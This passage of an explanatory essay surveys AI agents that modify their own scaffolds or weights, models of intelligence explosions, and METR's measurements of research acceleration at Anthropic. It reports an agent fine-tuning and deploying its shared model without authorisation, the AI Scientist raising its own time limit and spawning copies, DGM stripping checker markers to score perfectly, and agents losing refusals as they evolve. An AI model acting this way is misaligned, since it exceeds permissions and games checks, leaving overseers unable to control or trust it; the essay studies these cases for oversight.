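The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and compared several kinds of training material:

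| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before practice | 39.7% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| Passage and the model's lists, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% |

Unlike the gain in Fan and colleagues' experiment, this one came from learning facts that the model could not previously recall. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% also directly measures how much better the model got at a step in self-improvement, since both versions learned from lists that they had written themselves. Most of that rise came in the first two rounds of practice.

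A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. A small Llama model chose how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its success rate was 20% before practice and 72.5% after, compared with 100% for settings chosen by people. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

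SEAL trains the same model that writes the material, so the model does change itself, but people designed the training program, the test questions and the request for a list. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) has the model write its own request. SEAL's model also showed forgetting, as its scores on earlier passages gradually declined when it learned new ones. Evaluating a single list took 30 to 45 seconds, because the program had to train and test a model each time.

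### SIA-W, which edits the scaffold and trains the model

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to an agent's scaffold with changes to its model's weights. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves an agent that runs on a different model, gpt-oss-120b. After each run, Claude reads the logs, decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the model further and, if it chooses training, picks the method. On all three test tasks, Claude began by rewriting the scaffold and switched to training the model when progress stalled.

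| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a program for graphics chips (microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy cell data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The 70.1% on the legal task may overstate how well the agent would do on new cases. The trained model wrote programs to classify cases, and training rewarded those programs for their scores on the test cases, so the test cases were not truly held out. On the cell data, the improvement came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives a model knowledge that scaffold edits can't, but a scaffold edit could easily have included those two lines.

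The conference abstract, *SIA-W*, reports smaller gains from adding weight updates: 16 points on the legal task, 19% less running time and a 19% better result on the cell data. The legal and cell-data gains are close to the earlier figures, but the earlier cut in running time was 92%. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that changes to the scaffold and to the weights are both optimized against the same fixed grader. The scaffold and the model can each adapt to the other's ways of exploiting that grader.

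SIA-W doesn't change the model that makes the decisions. Claude trains another network and is no better at the job afterwards.

### Redesigning a network during training

The three approaches above leave the layout of the network's layers unchanged. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that changes the layout too, which makes it the closest match to "architecture" in the narrow sense. The agent works inside another network's training run, where it looks for things the network is failing to learn. It can change the data, the training goal, the rule for updating weights or the layers. It often writes a short program and inserts it as a new "code layer". Ordinary training then adjusts the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

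One experiment used CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms such as sorting. A normally trained network could handle inputs of the sizes it was trained on but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. A short program can apply the same rule at every size, while ordinary training may produce a shortcut that works only on the sizes in the training data. This seems closer to a new ability than the gain from shorter answers, though the agent supplied part of it as ready-made code.

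doubleAI also had a model work on itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a code layer that reads its own hidden states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. The two competitions have only about 60 problems between them, so seven points is roughly four problems.

A code layer is a program, so it is easier to read than a change to billions of weights. However, its inputs are hidden states, which have no labels, so a reviewer could follow every step of the calculation and still not know what the numbers stand for. doubleAI describes many of the layers as "alien".

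| System | What the model or agent chooses | What changes | Does it change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | New values for the weights | Weights, without training | Yes |
| SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues) | Training material and some settings | Weights, through a fixed training program | Yes |
| SIA-W (Hebbar and colleagues) | Scaffold code and training method | Scaffold and weights | No, Claude changes gpt-oss-120b |
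| doubleAI, CLRS-Text | Code layers and other parts of training | Layers and weights | No, an agent changes another network |
| doubleAI, DeepSeek | A code layer | The layers of the network | Yes |

All the models that changed themselves had open weights. An agent running on a closed model, such as Claude, normally has no access to its model's weights, so it can train only some other network. Changing an open-weights model can take little computing power. Each of the sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Their model edited its weights because researchers told it to, but at least one agent has fine-tuned its own model without being asked.

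## Agents that changed their own system without being asked

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security company Irregular, describes a software maintenance agent that fine-tuned its own model without being asked. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers from an application, and asked it to make the system handle those requests correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or installing a new model. The agent fine-tuned the application's model and put the new version into service. The same model also powered the agent, so future copies of the agent would run on the new weights too.

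### One model in two roles

Irregular built a system like one a company might run on its own computers to save money or keep its data private. One copy of an open-weights model powered the coding agent and another powered the application, and both loaded their weights from the same file.

The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented, so the model was unlikely to have learned it in training. A user might ask for a new table column containing each rating minus 1.09, and the application had to write the line of kelp to create it. Before the repair, it got 0% of the held-out queries right, which made any later improvement easy to measure.

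The agent could edit the application's code, run tests, use training software, change the model's weights and install a new model, so it had several ways to attempt a repair. The first two in this table are hypothetical examples, and the third is what the agent did.

| Repair | What changes | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Put kelp's rules and some examples in the application's prompt | The application | Nothing |
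| Write ordinary code that produces or corrects the kelp | The application | Nothing |
| Fine-tune the shared model | The weights | Every service and agent that uses the model |

This is self-modification by the earlier definition, because the new weights stay in place for later tasks. Irregular uses the term "agentic self-modification" only for changes to a deployed model that nobody explicitly asked the agent to make. That excludes Fan and colleagues' model, which edited its weights when instructed to.

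It is less clear that the agent improved itself. The repair was meant to make the application better on the subject of kelp, which the coding agent didn't particularly need to know about for its own work. Fine-tuning on one subject can also make a model worse at others. SEAL's model, for example, lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages. Future copies of the agent could therefore be worse at maintaining software even if the application's users were happy.

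### When agents chose to fine-tune

Irregular varied the conditions and found that whether agents proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on the model's abilities and on what was available to it. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself.

Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the project's files suggested it, so they were probably not just following a hint in the text. But the tools themselves may have been a hint. An engineer who finds training software, the model's weights and a way to install a new model on the same machine could reasonably assume that somebody there sometimes retrains the model.

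The agents proposed the full update more reliably than they completed it. A proposal takes only a sentence, while an update requires suitable training examples, a working training run and a correct installation, and a mistake in any of these can stop it.

A low completion rate would offer limited protection to an organisation that uses agents heavily. As an invented example, suppose its agents handle 2,000 maintenance tasks a month, propose fine-tuning in 5% of them, and complete one in ten of the updates they propose. The organisation would get 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10 new models a month that nobody asked for. Better models would probably raise the completion rate, and Irregular's results suggest they might also raise the proposal rate.

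### Side effects of the new weights

Irregular also demonstrated two harmful effects that the new weights could have. The updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the updated model no longer refused a type of request that it had previously learned to turn down. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

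A company can normally protect a confidential file by limiting who can open it, but the first effect weakens this protection. Once a model has learned the contents, anyone who can use the model may be able to get at them, and deleting the file won't prevent this. The lost refusal could be just as hard to notice, because someone testing the repair would naturally try kelp queries.

These demonstrations show that such effects are possible but don't establish how often a routine repair would cause them. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an earlier study of agents that change through experience, supports the general concern. It describes agents that develop new risks and vulnerabilities while improving themselves, without an outside attacker.

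### A requested end by an unauthorised means

In the experiment, the researchers asked for a working application without saying how to get one, and gave the agent everything it needed to retrain the model. Fine-tuning was a sensible way to do what they asked, and it changed the agent only because the agent and the application shared a model. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that the agent wanted to change itself.

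The effect of an easier repair supports the same conclusion. When the application had a clear fix, the results shifted toward that simpler route, as expected if an agent was just trying to get the application working. An agent looking for a chance to alter its own weights would have had little reason to lose interest in doing so.

A more direct test would be to give the agent and the application separate models. If agents proposed fine-tuning the application's model just as often when it wasn't also their own, then the change to themselves would be incidental. If they proposed it much less often, there would have to be another explanation.

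The behaviour also doesn't look like the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. An agent trying to protect its current goals would be wary of any training that might alter them, even training on a query language. Irregular's agent seems closer to the "ignorant" agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, which overlooks how a rewrite will affect its later behaviour.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects more generally to calling agents "rogue", describing it as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Writing a week before Irregular's report, Moody was discussing three incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. The objection applies even better to Irregular's agent, which installed a new model using a method the researchers had given it, without having to escape anything.

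### Ordinary engineering or a cause for concern

Engineers routinely fine-tune open-weights models, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to choose one. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents a cheap method for training coding agents on an organisation's private code. Training an agent with 32 billion weights cost about $2,000. These specialised models could match or beat the larger model that produced their training data, and *SERA* recommends that teams fine-tune and deploy again as their code changes. If a human engineer had fixed the kelp application by fine-tuning its model, colleagues might have thought it a good solution.

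On this view, the fault lies with whoever set up the system, because the instruction ruled nothing out and the agent's permissions covered every step. An organisation that doesn't want an agent to replace a model can withhold that permission, as it would with a new employee.

I find this persuasive as an account of why the agent acted as it did.

It is weaker as a defence of the outcome, because having access to something is different from having permission to change it. An engineer with the password to a shared model would normally ask before replacing it to fix one application, since other people depend on it. Irregular similarly argues that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate, but that together they produced a lasting change nobody had separately authorised.

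The harm also doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A model can leak confidential information whether the agent that trained it was scheming or fixing a bug. An organisation can't rely on the agent to notice a faulty update, either. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its own accuracy to zero. If an agent installed an update like that on a shared model, it would disable every service that used the model and the agents that might have repaired it.

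A subtler fault could last longer. The next copy of the agent would run on the altered weights and might respond to the next complaint by training the model again. After several rounds, the model could be quite different from the one the organisation had tested, even though each update had answered a reasonable request.

*Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent that changes important weights with people's knowledge. Engineers give the agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a goal for a recommendation model that selects what users of a large online service see. The agent uses one day's data to measure the effects of possible edits, repeats the measurement on other days, and discards edits that help on some days and hurt on others. It has tried more than 2,000 configurations. Engineers then choose which candidates to test on real users and which to release, and the agent deploys an edited model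 only after an engineer approves.

That agent has at least as much technical freedom as Irregular's, and it works on a model that matters to far more people. But the engineers asked for changes to the weights, and they know when a change is about to take effect. The agent also edits a separate model, so a bad edit can't impair its own ability to correct the mistake. Irregular likewise recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model and how people approve the result.

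### The AI Scientist's time limit

An often-cited earlier episode, from August 2024, involved the AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system. Some of its experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the system sometimes responded by trying to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four.

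In another run, the AI Scientist wrote experiment code that launched a new copy of itself. Each copy did the same, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. A third run saved the experiment's state after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

The AI Scientist edited the code for its experiment, which Sakana's researchers called "its own execution script", a phrase that makes the episode sound like self-modification. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) explains that the user supplies this code in a file called experiment.py, and that the system tests an idea by having a coding assistant rewrite the file up to five times. Editing the file was therefore part of the system's normal operation. The edits, including the new time limit, left the AI Scientist's model, prompts and control logic unchanged, so the next experiment would begin with the same system.

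The system may not have broken a rule. The code and prompts that Sakana released don't mark the time limit as off limits, although they don't include the exact code from the published example. The runaway copies may have come from a misunderstanding, since the instructions didn't make clear who would run the experiment after each edit. That would fit with the system's other mistakes. In the 2025 evaluation, coding errors stopped the experiments for five of its twelve ideas from running, and another experiment, meant to compare four values of a setting, used the same value throughout.

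Both agents had a goal, met an obstacle, and changed something the researchers had expected to stay the same. The Ars Technica article that Slashdot quoted in 2024 said the AI Scientist's behaviour posed no immediate risk but was a reason not to let an AI system run unsupervised without isolating it from the outside world. It added that a model doesn't have to be self-aware for such behaviour to matter. Irregular's case is more serious because the agent changed a model in service, and the change lasted.

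The AI Scientist ran with very little isolation, and its developers recommended stricter limits on its storage and internet access. They also saw some benefit in its freedom, because every run that produced a paper had found and fixed one recurring error without help. Later research agents have some of that freedom within firmer limits. The agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) can adjust its own time limit up to a ceiling it can't raise. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own scaffold but can't edit the separate core program that tracks its spending. Once a run reaches its spending limit, the core program ends it at the next model call, whatever the agent has written in its own code.

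## Whether self-modification makes improvement speed up

An agent that changes itself might become better at making the next change. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a series of such steps could carry machines far beyond human ability, and called this an "intelligence explosion". It could start with coding agents that edit themselves, or at AI companies, which use each model to help build the next. Most of the measurements come from the companies.

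### Good's argument

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the original passage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. This machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
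5. Human intelligence would be left far behind.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute if step 1 is accepted, at least for design work that doesn't depend on slow experiments. Step 4, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good, is weaker. A machine that beats people at design might still find only a small improvement on itself, and its successor a smaller one. If the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were half the one before, the total would never exceed 20.

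The argument also has no timescale. All five steps could be true of a process that took three centuries, which would be too slow to call an explosion.

Accelerating improvement doesn't require an agent to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that I. J. Good was describing a feedback process in technology, which could involve many AI agents, people and automated tests. A company whose models help design their successors would be an example of such a process.

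### Improving and speeding up

Improvement speeds up only if the time a system takes to double in quality gets shorter. A system that doubles in quality every year is 1,024 times as good after ten years, but its improvement hasn't sped up, because every doubling took a year.

Self-modification could also speed up improvement once and then no further. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never any faster. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, which could be dangerous even if the speedup didn't compound.

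Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on the scale. Measured in Elo points, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### A simple model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up.

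A simple version of the model has one parameter, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality here means how much useful research a given amount of computing power can produce.

To double quality, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the chips do twice as much work each month. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

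2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took 12.

| r | Second doubling | Fourth | Tenth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 52 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 15.1 | 24 | 96 | 419 |

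With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, so the whole endless series, including the first doubling, takes 12 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 58 months. With r = 0.75, the tenth doubling alone takes 96 months.

Software still improves 1,024-fold in the slow case, but this takes 35 years instead of less than four and a half. The slow case meets the strict definition of recursive self-improvement because every version is better at research than the one before. An experiment can therefore show that an agent has become better at improving agents without showing that progress will speed up.

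### Estimates of r

Forethought compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which implies that r is above 1. If so, AI that could do all the research might produce dramatically better AI within months, even without more chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and for two areas the 90% interval extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data therefore favour progressively shorter doublings but don't rule out progressively longer ones.

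Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months and assume that nothing else slows progress.

The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make progress about 2.6 times as fast (2^1.4). Economists usually assume the pace would less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work, a problem Chan and colleagues also list. If the pace exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the value of r matters more than this assumption.

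The estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. But most estimates leave out improvements to scaffolds and to the later stages of training, which could make them too low. Counting published authors as a measure of research effort could bias the estimates in either direction.

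The two papers aren't independent, since Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, also contributed to the later paper. That paper, written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, presents an explosion as a possibility that the evidence supports, but repeatedly describes the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

### What the model leaves out

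Computing power for experiments, rather than the number of automated researchers, might limit how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's models. But they also cite an analysis in which a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. The constraint is much weaker if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale, but nobody has enough data to say whether they can.

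Choosing better experiments would also help. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. If that holds more widely, automated researchers would waste less computing power on poor ideas.

Large training runs can take three months or more, however skilled the researchers are. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to shorten these runs, and developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run.

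The model treats r as constant, but software can't improve forever on the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

Ord thinks that time deserves more attention than it gets. The table's formula treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the "generation time", and proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generation time has a minimum, capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how large each improvement is.

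Suppose that each generation brings one doubling and that no generation can take less than three months. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the seventh takes exactly three months, and so does every later one. Progress then stays at four times its original pace. But the first ten doublings take 56 months instead of 52, so the limit that rules out infinite growth barely delays a thousandfold improvement. (The three-month minimum is invented.)

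Ord considers it plausible that progress will speed up as machines take over the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Ord is sceptical of the fastest loop, in which an agent repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold. One pass through this loop can take seconds, but scaffolds are only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. The hyperagents described earlier, which had a frozen model, levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

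### Evidence from self-modifying agents

Experiments on self-modifying agents provide little evidence that improvement speeds up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the September 2026 survey, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds that they have not been shown to improve themselves at a reliably accelerating rate.

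Few researchers have run the experiment that would show whether self-modification makes improvement speed up. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, but only four tested the claim by giving the old and new procedures the same starting system and the same budget.

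In one of the four, the new procedure raised the score by 7.2 points and the old one by 4.9. Another had mixed results. The audit doesn't count *Hyperagents* because its task agent moved to the new domain along with the meta agent, although the team also tried moving the meta agent alone.

Even a clear win for the new procedure would show an improvement at only one step. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations and find that the advantage kept growing.

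Rising scores from an ordinary run can't replace this test. Suppose an early version of an agent gains 0.1 in a round and a later version gains 0.8. The later version may be a better improver, or it may have reached a point where any improver could have gained 0.8. Chen and colleagues prove that, when each state of the system appears with only one improver, the two explanations can produce the same data. An agent could also keep getting better at improving itself while its gains shrank, if it was approaching the top of the benchmark.

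### Measurements at Anthropic

There is stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research inside companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

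METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures, which come mainly from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
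|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

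Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence, so its assessment is more useful than the company's own statements or its staff's impressions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

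Anthropic's public statements were also more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

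The difference matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in this assessment.

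### A faster pace and a compounding one

Doubling the pace of research once isn't an intelligence explosion. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. The speed-up at Anthropic could come from AI taking over a larger share of the work rather than from compounding. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

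As AI does a larger share of the research, progress speeds up even if r is well below 1. Once AI does all of it, this source of acceleration ends, and r determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer. Measurements taken while AI is still taking over the work may therefore be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

The speed-up at Anthropic also isn't evidence about self-modification in particular, because agents can help to build a later model without changing themselves.

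Statements from other companies are less informative about whether using AI makes their models improve faster, because they describe how widely the companies use it. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reports using AI in almost every part of the company, and Google reports using it, to varying degrees, for nearly all its coding, technical design and work on research ideas.

### Longer tasks and missing judgement

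METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The updated plot adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

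A constant doubling time means very fast growth but not acceleration. But Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time fell from roughly seven months at first to about three since 2024. The exponential trend in METR's update suggests that it has not kept shrinking, although the new tasks make the comparison less certain.

Ord also warns against using time horizons to detect an explosion. A time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the model could still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

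Some of METR's other tests support this caution. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgement and have no automatic check. Work that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that AI can already pick out promising ideas in some settings, so the weakness may be greatest when results are slow to arrive or hard to score.

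### Explosion, fizzle or bottleneck

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways that they thought it might go:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and its contribution makes progress 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast. Tasks that were hard to automate soon give way.
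- **Fizzle:** AI takes over the research, but each improvement takes so much work or computing power that progress levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** Some tasks stay with people and hold back everything else. The name comes from a rule about computers, by which speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less as the other parts become the bottleneck.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, people find that progress now depends on something else that AI can't do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

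The first two correspond to r above and below 1. In the other two, AI never does all the research, so the simple model doesn't apply. Suppose AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would be ten times as fast and couldn't get any faster until AI took over some of the remaining 10%. Chan and colleagues answer that automation could, in principle, advance fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks, but acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult.

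The workshop's participants didn't agree on whether progress would more likely accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the question in advance, because people on each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. Someone who expects slow progress could say that the tasks AI has learned so far were the easy ones to define and score, while someone who expects fast progress could say that a current weakness is only a problem with the tools. The second argument seems to have been right about at least one weakness, the report's example of operating a mouse and keyboard. By August 2026 the self-modifying agent Ouroboros could do most of the tasks on a benchmark of desktop computer use.

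Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because estimates of r depend on it. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times. But Ord also shows that proving an explosion is under way, or ruling one out, requires assumptions about future growth as well as data on past growth. When r is near 1, a small difference in returns determines whether doubling times shrink or grow, and current measures of AI capability are too rough to detect that difference.

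## How changes an agent makes to itself can be checked and authorised

Even if self-modification never accelerates improvement, someone has to decide whether each new version of an agent is fit to use. Organisations usually test and approve a program, then expect it to stay the same until the next release, but an agent that edits itself changes after it has been approved.

### Why self-modification is hard to oversee

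An approval covers the version that someone tested, but a different version may be running a week later. Hope, the Ouroboros agent that edits its own code, made almost seven changes a day. An auditor's approval of Hope at the start of a month would have been about 200 changes out of date by the end.

Tests also measure only part of what matters. A coding benchmark doesn't record whether an agent still refuses to write malware, so a loop that selects for coding scores could keep a version that has stopped refusing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection works against safety unless the score includes it, because precautions reduce performance. This argument is most convincing for precautions that lower scores on the test tasks, such as asking the user to confirm each deletion. Refusing to write malware doesn't lower the score on a benchmark without any requests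 for malware, so an agent would more likely lose that behaviour as a side effect of some other change.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose an agent starts saving customers' addresses in its notes so that it doesn't have to ask for them twice. A month later, it starts attaching its notes to the reports it sends to suppliers. Suppliers now receive customers' addresses, although a reviewer who read only the latest edit would have seen nothing wrong with it. With eighty changes, a reviewer would have 3,160 pairs to check (80 × 79 / 2), and some faults appear only when three or more changes are combined.

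People may also be unable to review every change. If reviewing a change takes 20 minutes, one agent working at Hope's pace needs more than two hours of a reviewer's time each day. Fifty such agents would need about 14 full-time reviewers. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of AI research themselves, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems in it.

An agent that has access to its evaluator can change what counts as success. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) got a perfect score by removing the markers that a checking program relied on.

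### How small risks add up

Suppose that each change an agent accepts has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that nobody notices. The chance that 80 changes in a row are all free of such faults is 0.99^80, or about 45%. So there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them carries a fault. Hope would have made 80 changes in 12 days. (The 1% is invented.)

This calculation assumes that every change is equally risky and that faults are independent. Real faults may cluster, because a reviewer who misses one kind of mistake will probably miss it again. Clustering would make it less likely that an agent has any faults, but the average number would still be 0.8 (80 × 0.01), so the agents that did have faults would tend to have several.

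The calculation also assumes that no later change removes an earlier fault, and it leaves out faults caused by combinations of changes. It gives a misspelt log message the same weight as a leak of customer data, so it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

Better checking delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If reviewers halved the rate of unnoticed faults to 0.5% of changes, the chance of at least one such fault in 80 changes would fall from 55% to 33%, but it would be back at 55% after 160 changes.

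*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that if an agent's compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in every generation, it will have fallen by about 40% after 50 generations. A test that tolerates a 1% drop from one version to the next would approve all 50. Comparing each version with the original instead, and allowing a drop of at most 5%, would stop the series at the sixth generation.

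The paper describes this arithmetic as universal, which is an overstatement. A loss is not guaranteed in every generation, and experiments have found declines of several shapes.

### Evidence that safety declines as agents adapt

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tests agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified problems for three rounds and saved summaries of useful strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. With the summaries, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

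In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds redesigning an agent to do better at short coding exercises. The best design made three separate attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for the original design. When the agent chose among its attempts, it could prefer a more detailed answer, and more detailed malware is usually more dangerous. The DGM also learned to make several attempts and submit the best one, so a reviewer would probably approve this kind of change.

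The speed of the decline varied. Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented gradually became less safe over 200 steps. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply by round 60. The researchers measured this with only ten test requests at a time, so the timing is more informative than the exact scores.

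In the tool experiments, agents across eight models created or used a tool unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. This result is harder to interpret because there is no earlier score to compare it with. It shows that tools written by agents are often unsafe, but not that writing them made the agents less careful.

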